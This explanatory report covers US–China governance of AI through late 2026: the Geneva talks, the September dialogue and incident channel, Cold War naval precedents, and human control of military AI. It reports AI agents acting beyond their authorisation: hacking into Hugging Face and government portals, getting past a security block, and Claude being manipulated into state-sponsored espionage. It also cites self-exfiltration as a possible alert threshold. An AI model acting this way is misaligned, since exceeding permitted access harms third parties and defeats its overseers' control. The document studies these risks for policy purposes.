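# Governance of AI between the great powers: what exists and why it trails the technology

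## What would count as governance of AI between great powers?

Governance of artificial intelligence (AI) between the great powers consists of the agreements, institutions and regular contacts through which rival states jointly deal with the technology's dangers. The United States and China matter most, and their companies build most of the world's frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Russia, the European Union, the United Kingdom and France matter on particular issues, such as nuclear weapons or regulation. A common claim is that AI is among the most powerful technologies states have ever had, and that they do almost nothing to govern it together.

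Washington and Beijing both act as if the first half of the claim were true. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) notes that President Trump has said of the rivalry with China that "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's latest five-year plan gives AI a central place. The second half is harder to judge. In May 2026, Mint's *US and China pursue guardrails to stop AI rivalry* reported that the two governments were considering official discussions because they recognized that the rush toward stronger models could set off a crisis neither could manage. By late September they had announced a dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents, but *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) described that month's summit as ending without a formal AI agreement. Whether this counts as governance depends on the standard applied.

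### Development and use

States could try to govern the development of AI or its use. Development covers how a company or laboratory trains a model, tests it, decides to release it and guards it against theft. Use covers what a state does with AI systems in weapons, intelligence work or cyber operations. In November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side of the talks with China, expected the two countries to exchange practices in both areas, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. The practices were for testing advanced models before release, which belongs to development, and for keeping human judgment in command, which belongs to use.

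Rules for military use and rules for frontier development bind different actors. A government commands its own armed forces and can promise how they will behave. Private companies do most frontier development, so a government's promise about training or release changes little until the government turns it into rules for those companies. Governing one also leaves the other ungoverned. An agreement to keep AI out of nuclear launch decisions would do nothing about a badly tested model that escapes its developer's control, and strict testing before release would not stop an army from connecting a well-tested model to its early-warning system.

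### Risks that cross borders

The case for joint rules is that no government can keep out some of AI's harms by acting alone. Accidents and loss of control are the most topical of these. OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, has acknowledged that its autonomous agents (programs that carry out online tasks by themselves) hacked into websites, including, according to The Straits Times, an Australian government data portal.

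Misuse by third parties is a different danger, because the system does what its user wants. In Mint's *China and America must get serious about AI risk*, Jake Sullivan, national security adviser under President Biden, gives the example of terrorists who use AI to make a new biological weapon that evades detection or treatment. An outbreak would threaten both powers, whichever country the model came from.

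Militaries can also escalate without malice. War on the Rocks reports that in the spring of 2026, during the American operation against Iran, AI produced an incorrect piece of intelligence that almost "started a war" between Washington and Beijing. The article gives few details, so the episode is more useful as an example of how AI could cause escalation than as evidence of how close the two countries came to war.

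An intruder might also steal a model's weights, the numbers it acquires in training, from a laboratory's servers and run the model without its developer's safeguards. Stephen Wu, an investment manager quoted in The Straits Times, asks whether a stolen model would even count as an "incident" under the planned US–China channel. Theft differs from the other risks because one of the great powers may be the thief and may gain by it.

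In practice the categories overlap. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, also quoted in The Straits Times, imagines AI agents breaking into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure. He writes that it is unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way. An accident in development would then become a military problem within hours.

### From talks to verified treaties

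The loosest instrument is talks, in which governments exchange views without taking on any obligations. American and Chinese officials and experts held such talks on AI risks in Geneva in 2024. Sullivan thinks it mattered that the meeting happened, but concedes in Mint that it produced no significant results. A declaration goes one step further by stating a common position. In November 2024, President Biden and President Xi Jinping declared that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Even this simple statement took more than a year to negotiate, according to Sullivan.

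The next category is confidence-building measures, which War on the Rocks defines as voluntary, non-binding steps that reduce opacity and make communication between rivals easier, in the hope of averting an accidental conflict. They do not limit what either side can build. The standard example is the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis showed how slowly diplomats communicated. Lawfare recounts that the Soviet ambassador in Washington had sent his messages by telegraph runner and had to hope the runner would not stop on the way. The two governments used the hotline during the Arab–Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973.

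Such measures are also easy to abandon. In 2023 Russia announced that it would stop sharing information about its armed forces under the Vienna Document, a European arrangement for exchanging military data. Hotlines also work only if the other side answers. Rush Doshi, who was China director on Biden's National Security Council, told Mint that Chinese officials did not answer after an American reconnaissance aircraft and a Chinese fighter collided in 2001, or when a Chinese surveillance balloon crossed the United States in 2023.

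A standing body is an office or committee that continues to operate between crises. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to create Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, one in the State Department and one in the Soviet defence ministry. In 2013 the United States and Russia extended the centres' work to cyber crises, which the founders had not had in mind. This ability to take on new problems is a good reason to want a standing body for a technology that changes as fast as AI.

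Treaties are the strongest form of governance. A binding treaty creates obligations under international law but may include no way to check compliance. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, for example, bans a whole class of weapons but has no inspectorate. A verified treaty adds a way to check. New START, the US–Russian nuclear arms treaty that expired in February 2026, provided for inspections at each side's bases. According to War on the Rocks, the great powers have little interest in new arms control.

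This ordering ranks instruments by how tightly they bind, and some observers worry that the looser ones will lead to the tighter ones. The R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* supports talking to Beijing about AI but warns against any drift toward enforceable limits on American companies. It points out that both the Biological Weapons Convention and the Washington Naval Treaty, which capped the battleship fleets of the 1920s, began as talks. A supporter of an AI treaty could cite the same two precedents as encouragement.

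### Official and unofficial talks

Diplomats call a meeting Track 1 when the participants act for their governments. Track 2 meetings are between scholars, former officials or company staff, who can speak freely but cannot commit anyone. If serving officials also attend, the meeting becomes Track 1.5. The Brookings Institution in Washington and a security centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing ran a Track 2 dialogue on AI in national security for five years, meeting in neutral countries with foundation funding, according to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*.

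Unofficial talks matter more in AI than in older fields of diplomacy because much of the expertise sits outside government. ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* says both governments are still in the early stages of forming positions and recruiting experts, and urges them to bring in outsiders who know AI safety. Those outsiders may draft a good rule, but only governments can adopt it.

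### The five tests

Whether an arrangement governs AI between the powers is a matter of degree, and five tests give a way of measuring it.

1. **Both powers take part.** A body that the United States or China has stayed out of may do useful work, but it does not regulate anything between them.
2. **It addresses advanced AI.** The arrangement has to deal with frontier models or military systems, from which the gravest risks come. A promise to cooperate on digital trade does not qualify.
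3. **A shared text exists.** If each government issues only its own summary, each remains free to remember a different meeting.
4. **The parties have arranged follow-up.** A date, an office or a named official will do.
5. **Each party can check whether the other complies.** This presupposes a text that asks for something definite.

Official talks on frontier AI can pass the first two tests but fail the third. A declaration usually passes three, and a standing body may pass four. Only an arrangement with some form of checking passes all five. The tests measure how much governance exists in documents and regular practice, not whether it would hold in a crisis.

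### How the tests work: the Incidents at Sea Agreement

The Incidents at Sea Agreement, from the Cold War, shows how the tests apply to a subject other than AI. In the 1960s, American and Soviet warships bumped one another, and aircraft from both sides made threatening passes. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the United States proposed talks in March 1968, and the Soviet Union accepted more than two and a half years later, in November 1970. The negotiation itself took eighteen days, split into two sessions of nine. In *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, Smith attributes this speed to naval staffs handling the talks as a practical matter, away from political attention. The American navy secretary and the Soviet navy's commander signed the agreement in Moscow on 25 May 1972.

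Both powers took part, so the agreement passes the first test. It passes the second if naval encounters are substituted for advanced AI, because its rules address the danger directly. Ships must keep clear of each other's formations, and may not simulate attacks on the other side's ships or shine lights onto their bridges. Aircraft may not perform aerobatics over them. Each side normally gives three to five days' notice of actions that could endanger ships or aircraft. The rules govern only how the fleets are used and, as the Federation of American Scientists points out, do not affect the size or weaponry of either fleet. The agreement also passes the third test, since its text appears in the American treaty series, under the State Department's *Prevention of incidents on and over high seas*, and took effect on the day of signature. The agreement therefore combines the content of a confidence-building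 measure with the legal form of a binding agreement.

Under the Incidents at Sea agreement, naval attachés pass on information about incidents as they occur, and the navies meet once a year to review the record. *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (Winkler, 2022) describes what happened in 1980, a few months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. The United States counted six Soviet violations around the USS Harlan County between 11 and 18 April, and two more incidents later that month. The US Navy's leaders considered postponing the review due in Moscow on 12 May. A Pentagon legal adviser objected that the Soviets might then treat the agreement as breached, and that the review existed to seek redress for violations. The delegation went but declined the lavish excursions.

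The agreement needs no inspectors to meet the fifth test, because every incident involves a crew from each side, so the party that suffers a violation also witnesses it. U.S. European Command's *US Navy Statement on INCSEA* (2017) describes the yearly meeting as a review of compliance, and there is some evidence that the reviews changed behaviour. Winkler records Navy Secretary John Lehman saying in 1983 that a pattern of Soviet harassment stopped after the Americans raised it at the meeting, and that the Americans had changed how their own aircraft approached Soviet bombers after Soviet complaints. By contrast, when one side trains an AI model inside a closed data centre, the other side has nobody there to see it.

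After the US-Soviet incidents at sea agreement, incidents fell from a hundred a year to forty within two years, according to Pedrozo (2012), *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement*. Relations were thawing at the same time, so the agreement can't be credited with the whole drop. The 1973 Arab-Israeli war is stronger evidence, since nearly 150 American and Soviet warships crowded into the eastern Mediterranean without a serious incident between them. Soviet ships did bump American ones in the Black Sea in 1988. Still, the model spread, and twelve NATO members, including the United States, signed such agreements with Moscow, according to the European Leadership Network's *Bilateral military agreements between NATO member states and the Soviet Union*.

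An agreement that once passed a test can later fail it, since arranging follow-up meetings doesn't ensure that they take place. The U.S. and Russian navies met in Moscow in May 2021 for their annual INCSEA (Incidents at Sea) consultations (U.S. Navy, *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Annual INCSEA Consultations in Moscow*, 2021). High-level military contact between the two countries broke off that year, and they agreed to restore it only in February 2026 (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

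The United States and China have a more limited agreement on safety at sea. Their defence ministries signed it in January 1998, establishing "a Consultation Mechanism to Strengthen Military Maritime Safety", according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Incidents at Sea Agreements*. It commits both powers to regular meetings under a written text, but it does not list forbidden manoeuvres as the 1972 agreement does, so there is little to check. It passes four tests. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, nonetheless take it as a model for AI, because it suggests that the two governments can keep a dialogue going when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both see some value in it.

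Pedrozo, a retired navy captain who was special assistant to the Pentagon's policy chief during the negotiations on the 1998 agreement, opposed giving China the fuller Soviet-style agreement. One of his reasons was that most of the harassment of American ships between 2005 and 2009 came from Chinese civilian agencies, sometimes joined by fishing boats and cargo ships, and a navy-to-navy agreement would not have covered any of them. Similarly, an AI agreement that bound only defence ministries would not cover the companies that train the models.

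### Why domestic law is something else

A state's law can change how companies abroad behave without any international agreement. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies to a company in California or Shenzhen that offers its model on the European market. If a separate European version costs too much, the company may follow the European rules everywhere. China's 2023 measures on generative AI apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, so a foreign provider must meet China's content and security requirements to serve users there.

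Laws of this kind cover the development of advanced AI, and regulators can investigate and punish violations. But they create no obligations between the powers. The EU owes China nothing under the AI Act and can amend it without consulting other powers, and the same is true of China and its own measures. The AI Act also exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it doesn't cover most of what armies and intelligence services do with AI.

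## What have the United States and China agreed about AI?

No treaty between the United States and China deals with AI. The two governments have made several announcements since November 2023, and after most of their meetings each side published its own account rather than signing a common text. The most recent announcements followed a meeting between President Trump and President Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026.

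### Woodside and Geneva

Presidents Biden and Xi discussed AI in Woodside, California, in November 2023. According to the White House, both affirmed that government experts from the two countries needed to meet about the risks of advanced AI systems. The experts' meeting took six months to arrange.

The talks took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra, who handled technology and national security on the White House staff, and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for emerging technology, led the American delegation, which also included Commerce Department officials. China sent officials from the foreign, science and industry ministries, the state planning commission, the internet regulator and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office. The Chinese delegation therefore included regulators as well as diplomats, and could have explained in some detail how China supervises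 its AI companies.

The governments issued separate summaries a day later, which Keaten and Chan compared in *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites 'misuse' of AI by China* (2024). Both sides called the talks constructive and accepted that AI carries risks. The Americans also raised the misuse of AI, "including by the PRC", though the White House spokeswoman did not say what kind of misuse. The Chinese objected to what CGTN's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024) called American "restrictions and repression" in AI. They also wanted the United Nations to be the main channel for global rules, which Keaten and Chan noted could sideline the United States.

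The United States objected to how China uses AI, and China objected to American efforts to restrict its access to the technology. Experts on model safety could not resolve either complaint. The two governments could have agreed to meet again, but neither summary gave a date for a second round.

### Twenty-eight months without talks

Official talks on AI did not resume until September 2026. The timeline in CCTV News' *中美AI “拐点”？* (2026) lists only one event between the Geneva talks and the spring of 2026, the Lima summit of November 2024, which produced the declaration on nuclear weapons. World Journal's *中學者：美想藉AI對話 拖延中國發展* reports that Wu Xinbo, who heads an institute of international studies at Fudan University, told a security forum in Beijing in mid-September 2026 that the two governments had not yet opened a dialogue on AI, evidently no longer counting Geneva. Wu favoured talks because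 he estimated that the two countries had ninety per cent of the world's AI capability, but he warned that Washington might use the talks to slow China down.

The restart came out of Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that the Chinese foreign ministry's spokesman, asked at a press briefing on 19 May, said the two presidents had discussed AI constructively and agreed to hold talks on it between their governments. The White House's fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), presented the summit mainly as a success for workers, farmers and industry. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a forum of specialists hosted at Stanford, called the promise of the newly announced channels uncertain.

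*Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that the two governments had announced few details by July. Concern had risen in both capitals since April, when the American company Anthropic released Mythos, a model with unprecedented capabilities for cyberattack. The article also reports that Jeannette Chu, formerly the senior export control attaché at the American embassy in Beijing, said at a public event that talking was worthwhile for its own sake because it let Washington see where China was heading and where it was vulnerable. That is as good a reason for Chinese officials to say very little as it is for American officials to attend.

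### New York, September 2026

The talks finally took place on Sunday 20 September, four days before the presidents met in Washington. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, spent about eight hours discussing trade and AI with Vice Premier He Lifeng and the trade negotiator Li Chenggang at JPMorgan Chase's headquarters, according to Gulf News' *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'*. Bessent said afterwards that the United States had proposed a mechanism for the two countries to notify each other of incidents such as security threats, and that the two sides would meet again.

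He told the broadcaster CNBC that the two sides had agreed on a formal dialogue with an emergency line, and that he hoped they would now discuss protocols and reach a common understanding of the main risks. According to Hong Kong Economic Journal's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*, he named runaway agents and non-state actors, including those in cyberspace, as risks, but did not name states.

China's commerce ministry confirmed the talks on 24 September. It listed tariffs, the trade truce and two planned councils for trade and investment, and said the two sides had held their first dialogue on AI "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism", according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). CCTV News' *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* named He and Bessent as the leads. Beijing had also called the Geneva meeting, which had a different format, the first meeting of an intergovernmental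 dialogue on AI.

### Two texts from one summit

Xi's state visit to Washington ran from Wednesday 23 to Friday 25 September. The White House published its fact sheet late on Friday night, and Xinhua, China's state news agency, reported the results on Saturday. The table compares the American terms, as given in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), with those in *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (Xinhua, 2026).

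| Point | White House | Xinhua |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | "Super intelligence" or "SI", by agreement of both sides | Artificial intelligence, or AI |
| Name of the dialogue | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | A dialogue on AI, with no proper name |
| Subject | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
| Next meeting | By November | In November |
| Incidents | A bilateral communication channel for SI incidents | A communication channel for AI-related incidents |

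Both accounts include a dialogue on risks and benefits, a further meeting and a line for incidents. They differ mainly over what to call the technology. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, also reported that Trump and Xi had agreed on the new term, but Xinhua reported no such agreement and kept writing "AI". Bessent himself had told reporters in New York that the body would be called "the US-China AI dialogue". CCTV News reported that Trump signed an order on 29 September renaming the technology throughout the American government, on the grounds that "artificial" suggests something fake.

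The difference between "superintelligence" (SI) and "AI" could matter if the two governments ever had to apply the text. Researchers generally use "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people, so a lawyer could argue that an accident with an ordinary chatbot was not an "SI incident". But the Trump administration uses the term for AI in general, so for now the two terms refer to the same thing.

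The dates also differ slightly. A meeting in October would have satisfied the American wording but not the Chinese wording. Under both texts, the two sides had to meet by the end of November.

Neither account described how the channel would work. Berkowitz noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using it and what each side would have to tell the other. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs at the summit, though analysts saw value in working groups that could keep disputes from escalating. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

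### From diplomats to trade negotiators

In 2024, White House and State Department officials met a Chinese delegation that included the foreign ministry. In 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and a Chinese vice premier who manages trade are leading the talks. Bessent also leads overall American relations with China, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*.

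The change has advantages. Both men have more authority than the officials who went to Geneva, and they talk often. The New York meeting was the eighth round of trade consultations, and Bessent, Greer and He spoke again by video on 6 November. The AI dialogue needs meeting dates and follow-up, which the trade talks can provide. Bessent can also discuss restrictions on access to AI chips, China's oldest complaint about American AI policy, because, as Mint reports, the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the new ones in November.

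That mixture is also a weakness, because AI safety has to compete with everything else on the agenda. Xinhua's *何立峰与美国财政部长贝森特、贸易代表格里尔举行视频通话* (2026) describes the November call as covering trade and China's objections to recent American restrictions. It does not mention AI, although the next round was due that month. Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* notes that the Board of Trade, which the presidents set up in May, seems to cover "non-sensitive goods" and exclude AI, advanced chips and military technology. The AI dialogue belongs to the wider consultations, not to that board, but the process around it was still designed for trade issues such as soybeans and tariffs, where each side can make small concessions and measure what it gets in return.

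A trade channel is also vulnerable to trade disputes. The current truce expires on 10 January 2027, and Washington accuses Beijing of failing to ease supplies of rare earths as promised, according to Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي* (2026). If the truce collapsed, the officials handling the dispute would also have to answer any AI alert. In 1972, by contrast, the Americans and Soviets left incidents at sea to naval staffs, who had few other disputes with each other.

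Above all, trade officials do not command armed forces. According to CCTV News, CNN reported in September that an American military AI system had wrongly identified a merchant ship as carrying nuclear material, and that troops had begun preparing to board it before an officer checked the intelligence. If such a ship were Chinese, Beijing would want to reach the Pentagon within minutes, and going through the Treasury would cause delay.

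The armed forces have their own contacts, which have been more active. Defence officials held two days of talks on crisis communication in Washington on 2 and 3 November, and a working group under the 1998 maritime safety agreement met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). The two militaries are also working on a memorandum about preventing accidents, although disagreements within the American administration have slowed it. A researcher from the US Center for Naval Analyses argued at the Beijing forum that these talks should include AI in military command, World Journal reports. Two separate channels would then cover AI, and someone would have to decide which one should handle an incident.

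### What Trump and Xi said in Shenzhen

The presidents met for about an hour on 19 November at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Nine days earlier, Bessent had announced that the meeting would advance the new dialogue, which he said should help "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems".

Xi told Trump that China and the United States should cooperate against AI's security risks and keep the technology "under human control", according to China's state news agency Xinhua, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that Beijing's summary called for more coordination on AI safety but did not mention American chip restrictions, which Washington had tightened three days earlier. The Chinese delegation had raised this grievance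 in its public statement in Geneva. The omission suggests that Beijing wanted the AI talks to continue, or at least did not want to spoil a friendly summit.

Trump was less consistent. At the APEC leaders' session he called the technology "almost completely good" with "some bad elements" that needed careful management. He also rejected "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI" (The Daily Jagran, 2026). Around the same time he told Fox News that he and Xi "both want regulations, moderate regulations for safety purposes", though not if the rules destroyed trillions of dollars in value. On Friday 20 November he told reporters at the White House that he and Xi had agreed to some "joint guardrails". *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026) reports the Fox News and White House remarks.

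These statements are consistent if "globalist" regulation means rules made in an international body and "moderate" regulation means rules the two governments arrange between themselves. In that case, Trump was ruling out the United Nations route that China had asked for in Geneva. He also did not say what the regulations would require.

The phrase "minimum guardrails", sometimes used to sum up the meeting, seems to be a paraphrase. The closest phrases on record are "joint guardrails" and "moderate regulations", which Trump used when speaking to journalists. Xinhua's account of Xi's remarks includes a general call for cooperation but nothing as specific as guardrails.

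The most specific result also came in a television interview. Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, and he counted this among the trip's main achievements, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the understanding appeared in no written statement after the talks. The Chinese phrase about human control is compatible with Bessent's version but much vaguer, because it doesn't mention weapons or military operations.

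### The missing November round

The September texts still called for another round of the dialogue by the end of the month. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese press report, said both sides had formally confirmed it for 27 November and were settling the agenda and participants. The article names no official as the source of the date. Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion piece published on 24 November, also said the next dialogue was set for November but gave no day.

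There is no good evidence that the meeting took place. By early December, neither government was known to have published a summary, a list of participants or a result. Officials may have talked privately, and the two governments may believe the Shenzhen summit served the meeting's purpose. Bessent had said in September that senior officials would meet there to discuss AI risks. But a one-hour meeting between the two presidents, with Iran, trade and farm purchases also on the agenda, is a poor substitute for a working session on alert procedures.

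A new US-China agriculture group met in Beijing on 23 and 24 November, and China's commerce ministry described the meeting the next day, according to Anews' *China, US hold 1st farm trade talks under Board of Trade* (2026). So the two governments can organize and report on a technical meeting at short notice when they want to. George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group told The Straits Times that they may prefer to start with something relatively easy, and farm trade is easier than AI or chips.

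Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University, also quoted in The Straits Times, thinks summits are valuable when they build institutions that can settle disputes without a president's involvement. By that standard, the AI dialogue has made little progress since September.

### How the incident channel would work

The channel has the clearest practical purpose of anything in the September package. If something goes badly wrong with an AI system in one country, its government should be able to tell the other quickly, before anyone mistakes the event for an attack.

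It is unclear whether the channel exists yet. Kevin Rudd, the former Australian prime minister who heads the Asia Society, told CCTV News around the beginning of October that, as far as he understood, it was already running. After the Shenzhen summit, The Straits Times described it as an agreement in principle to explore a notification mechanism, whose scope and operation were still unclear. Both may be right, if officials exchanged contact details in September and left the rules for later. In *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from the Chinese state-media account Yuyuan Tantian, a person involved in the Chinese negotiations said that time had been very short and that the governments planned to take up specifics in November.

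#### What triggers a call

Bessent says either side should be able to promptly warn the other of serious incidents involving its own models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The term "serious" still needs to be defined, and Yuyuan Tantian wants the two sides to begin by agreeing on what counts as a major risk and which kinds of behaviour amount to a severe loss of control.

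The two governments could define the threshold for an alert by damage, for instance to a hospital or a power grid in the other country. Damage is relatively easy to recognize, but the alert would come only after the harm. They could instead define the threshold by behaviour, such as a model copying itself out of its developer's servers. That would give earlier warning but also produce more false alarms and more disclosures that embarrass a company. Each government would probably want a low threshold for the other side's incidents and a high one for its own.

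#### Who answers

EconoTimes notes that public statements do not name the office that would staff the line. The Treasury and the vice premier's office lead the dialogue, but neither is an obvious place to station a technician overnight. The person who answers needs to understand a report about a misbehaving model and quickly reach whoever can shut it down or stop a military response.

Chris Lehane, who runs global policy at OpenAI, has compared the idea to the "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow. The comparison is a good one because the 1963 hotline, despite its nickname, carried written messages over an encrypted telegraph link, as CCTV News explains. Written messages would suit AI incidents too, since they leave a record, translators can check them, and a technical team can attach details that an official might get wrong over the phone.

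#### What each side must disclose

According to Yuyuan Tantian, the parties have yet to settle which incidents they must report, how soon, what information they must share, and what happens if one of them fails to comply. A useful alert would include at least the kind of system involved, whether anyone intended the action, and whether the developer has regained control. The receiving government would also want to know which of its networks to check.

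More detail would make the warning more useful but riskier to send. An account of how an AI agent broke into a server shows defenders what to repair and attackers what to try. It may also reveal how advanced the model is, which rival intelligence services want to know. A government will therefore be tempted to send a short message that is accurate but nearly useless.

#### What happens if nobody picks up

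The record of earlier crises between the two countries is discouraging. On 1 April 2001 an American EP-3 reconnaissance aircraft collided with a Chinese fighter near the island of Hainan. The fighter's pilot died, and the American crew of 24 made an emergency landing on the island, where China held them for eleven days. American officials tried to reach their Chinese counterparts in the first hours after the collision and got no answer.

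The Pentagon and China's defence ministry agreed in 2008 on a direct telephone link, which they had lacked in 2001. The link was in place in February 2023, when an American fighter shot down a Chinese surveillance balloon off South Carolina. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin then asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, but Beijing refused, saying that the United States had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation.

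Officials may leave a call unanswered because they do not yet have instructions or know what happened, and would have to say something if they picked up. They may also refuse a call to show displeasure. Better equipment would remove neither motive. The governments could reduce the problem by agreeing that a duty officer will confirm receipt of every alert within a fixed time, without commenting on its content. The caller would then know that the warning had arrived, and nobody would be committed to a position. Regular test messages would also help, because an unanswered test in a quiet week would be a sign that real alerts might go unanswered too.

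### Hugging Face and the problem of not knowing

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, an American platform where developers share AI models, between 11 and 13 July 2026. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI found only on 20 July that its agents were likely responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). METR, an American group that measures what AI systems can do, investigated independently and reported in August that about 700 agents had taken part in the attack.

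If the threshold for calling Beijing were damage to the other country, Washington would have had no reason to call, because the known victim was American. A threshold based on loss of control would have given it good reason, since a large group of agents had attacked a real company without anyone ordering them to, and the same could happen to a company in Shanghai.

Suppose it had. Chinese investigators would have traced the attack to machines in the United States, perhaps within a day or two, and Beijing would have used the channel to ask whether the American government was responsible. For about a week, Washington could honestly have replied only that it did not know, which sounds much like a denial to a suspicious listener. The channel would still have helped somewhat if Washington had promised to investigate and reported back on 20 July, but it could not have provided the answer before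 OpenAI did.

A government can pass on only what its companies tell it. Bessent blamed the Hugging Face incident on OpenAI's management and said that the laboratories could slow their research at any time, Hong Kong Economic Journal reports. Holding companies responsible is reasonable, but it does not get information to the Treasury. In June an OpenAI agent collecting medical data got past a security block, entered an Australian government health portal and took internal files. OpenAI apologized publicly on 28 September, according to CCTV News. If an international agreement required governments to report incidents within hours, each government would have to require its laboratories to report even faster.

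### When one side is the accused

In November 2025 Anthropic announced that it had disrupted an espionage campaign in which its Claude model had carried out much of the hacking, and it attributed the campaign to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The channel is poorly suited to a case like this. The operators had deceived the model into doing what they wanted, so nobody had lost control of it, and on Anthropic's account they were working for one of the two governments that would be using the channel.

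Bessent's formula, taken literally, requires each side to warn the other about incidents involving its own models. Because Claude is an American model, Washington would have had to alert Beijing to an operation that, if Anthropic was right, Beijing had sponsored. The attackers would have learned from the alert that their victims had noticed them, and perhaps how. No intelligence service would agree to send it before the investigation was over.

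Afterwards, the United States could have used the line to complain. China would presumably have denied involvement, as states accused of espionage usually do, and the complaint would have achieved no more than an ordinary diplomatic protest. Bessent's list of risks in September, which included runaway agents and non-state actors, suggests that he would rather keep state operations out of the dialogue. Leaving them out makes agreement easier, but it also leaves a gap, because a government that detects an AI-run intrusion may not know for days whether it comes from a criminal gang, a runaway agent or a foreign intelligence service.

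The channel might still help during such a case if both sides could ask questions without making accusations. One government would send the technical signs of the intrusion and ask whether the other recognized them. The other would have a strong interest in saying that an attack was an accident, but it could easily deny espionage, leaving the first government no wiser. The channel is therefore most useful for events that neither government wanted, though mutual suspicion will make even those harder to handle. Frudd reports that on the day Bessent announced the understanding on military AI, he also told CNBC that AI-based attacks came from Chinese models, which he called "dangerous".

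### The five tests applied

The table applies the five tests to the official record as it stood in early December 2026.

| Arrangement | Both powers take part | Advanced AI | Shared text | Follow-up | Compliance can be checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva talks, May 2024 | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| AI or SI dialogue, September 2026 | Yes | Yes | No, two similar texts | Yes on paper | No |
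| Incident channel, September 2026 | Yes | Yes | No, two similar texts | Only through the dialogue | Hardly |
| Military understanding, Shenzhen, November 2026 | Yes | Yes | No | None announced | No |

By a strict standard, the American and Chinese accounts from September do not count as a shared text. A more generous judge could accept them, since they agree on every practical point and the dispute over "SI" has not stopped anything so far. But the accounts are so short that agreement was easy. A real test would be a common text on thresholds and reporting times, where the two governments have something to disagree about.

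The dialogue meets the test for follow-up because the September announcements set a month for the next round and both governments had named a lead official. If the November round did not take place, the arrangement failed at its first scheduled date. The working group under the 1998 maritime agreement, by contrast, met in the week of the Shenzhen summit.

Verification is the weakest point. A rule about confirming receipt would be easy to monitor, because either side would notice if the other failed to answer a call. The more important promise, to report one's own incidents, would be harder to monitor. Unlike a near-collision at sea, a model's escape inside a Chinese or American data centre has no foreign witness, and if it does no damage abroad, the other government may never learn about it.

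## What rules do the great powers accept for AI in weapons and nuclear command?

The United States and China have twice announced that humans should stay in control of military AI, in Lima in 2024 and in Shenzhen in 2026, but neither announcement defined human control. Larger groups of states have tried to be more precise, mostly at the United Nations in Geneva, where the United States and Russia have resisted binding rules and China has not committed itself to a position.

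### Lima: the decision to use nuclear weapons

In 2022 the United States, Britain and France committed themselves to keeping humans in control of their nuclear weapons. In May 2024, the month of the Geneva talks, an American official urged China to do the same. RSIS's *Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks* (2024), a commentary from Singapore, describes such a commitment as the most promising subject for the next round, and as urgent because China's arsenal had grown from an estimated 350 warheads in 2021 to about 500 by January 2024.

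When Biden and Xi met on 16 November 2024, they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", and both governments included this in their own accounts of the meeting. The two leaders also called for prudence in developing military AI.

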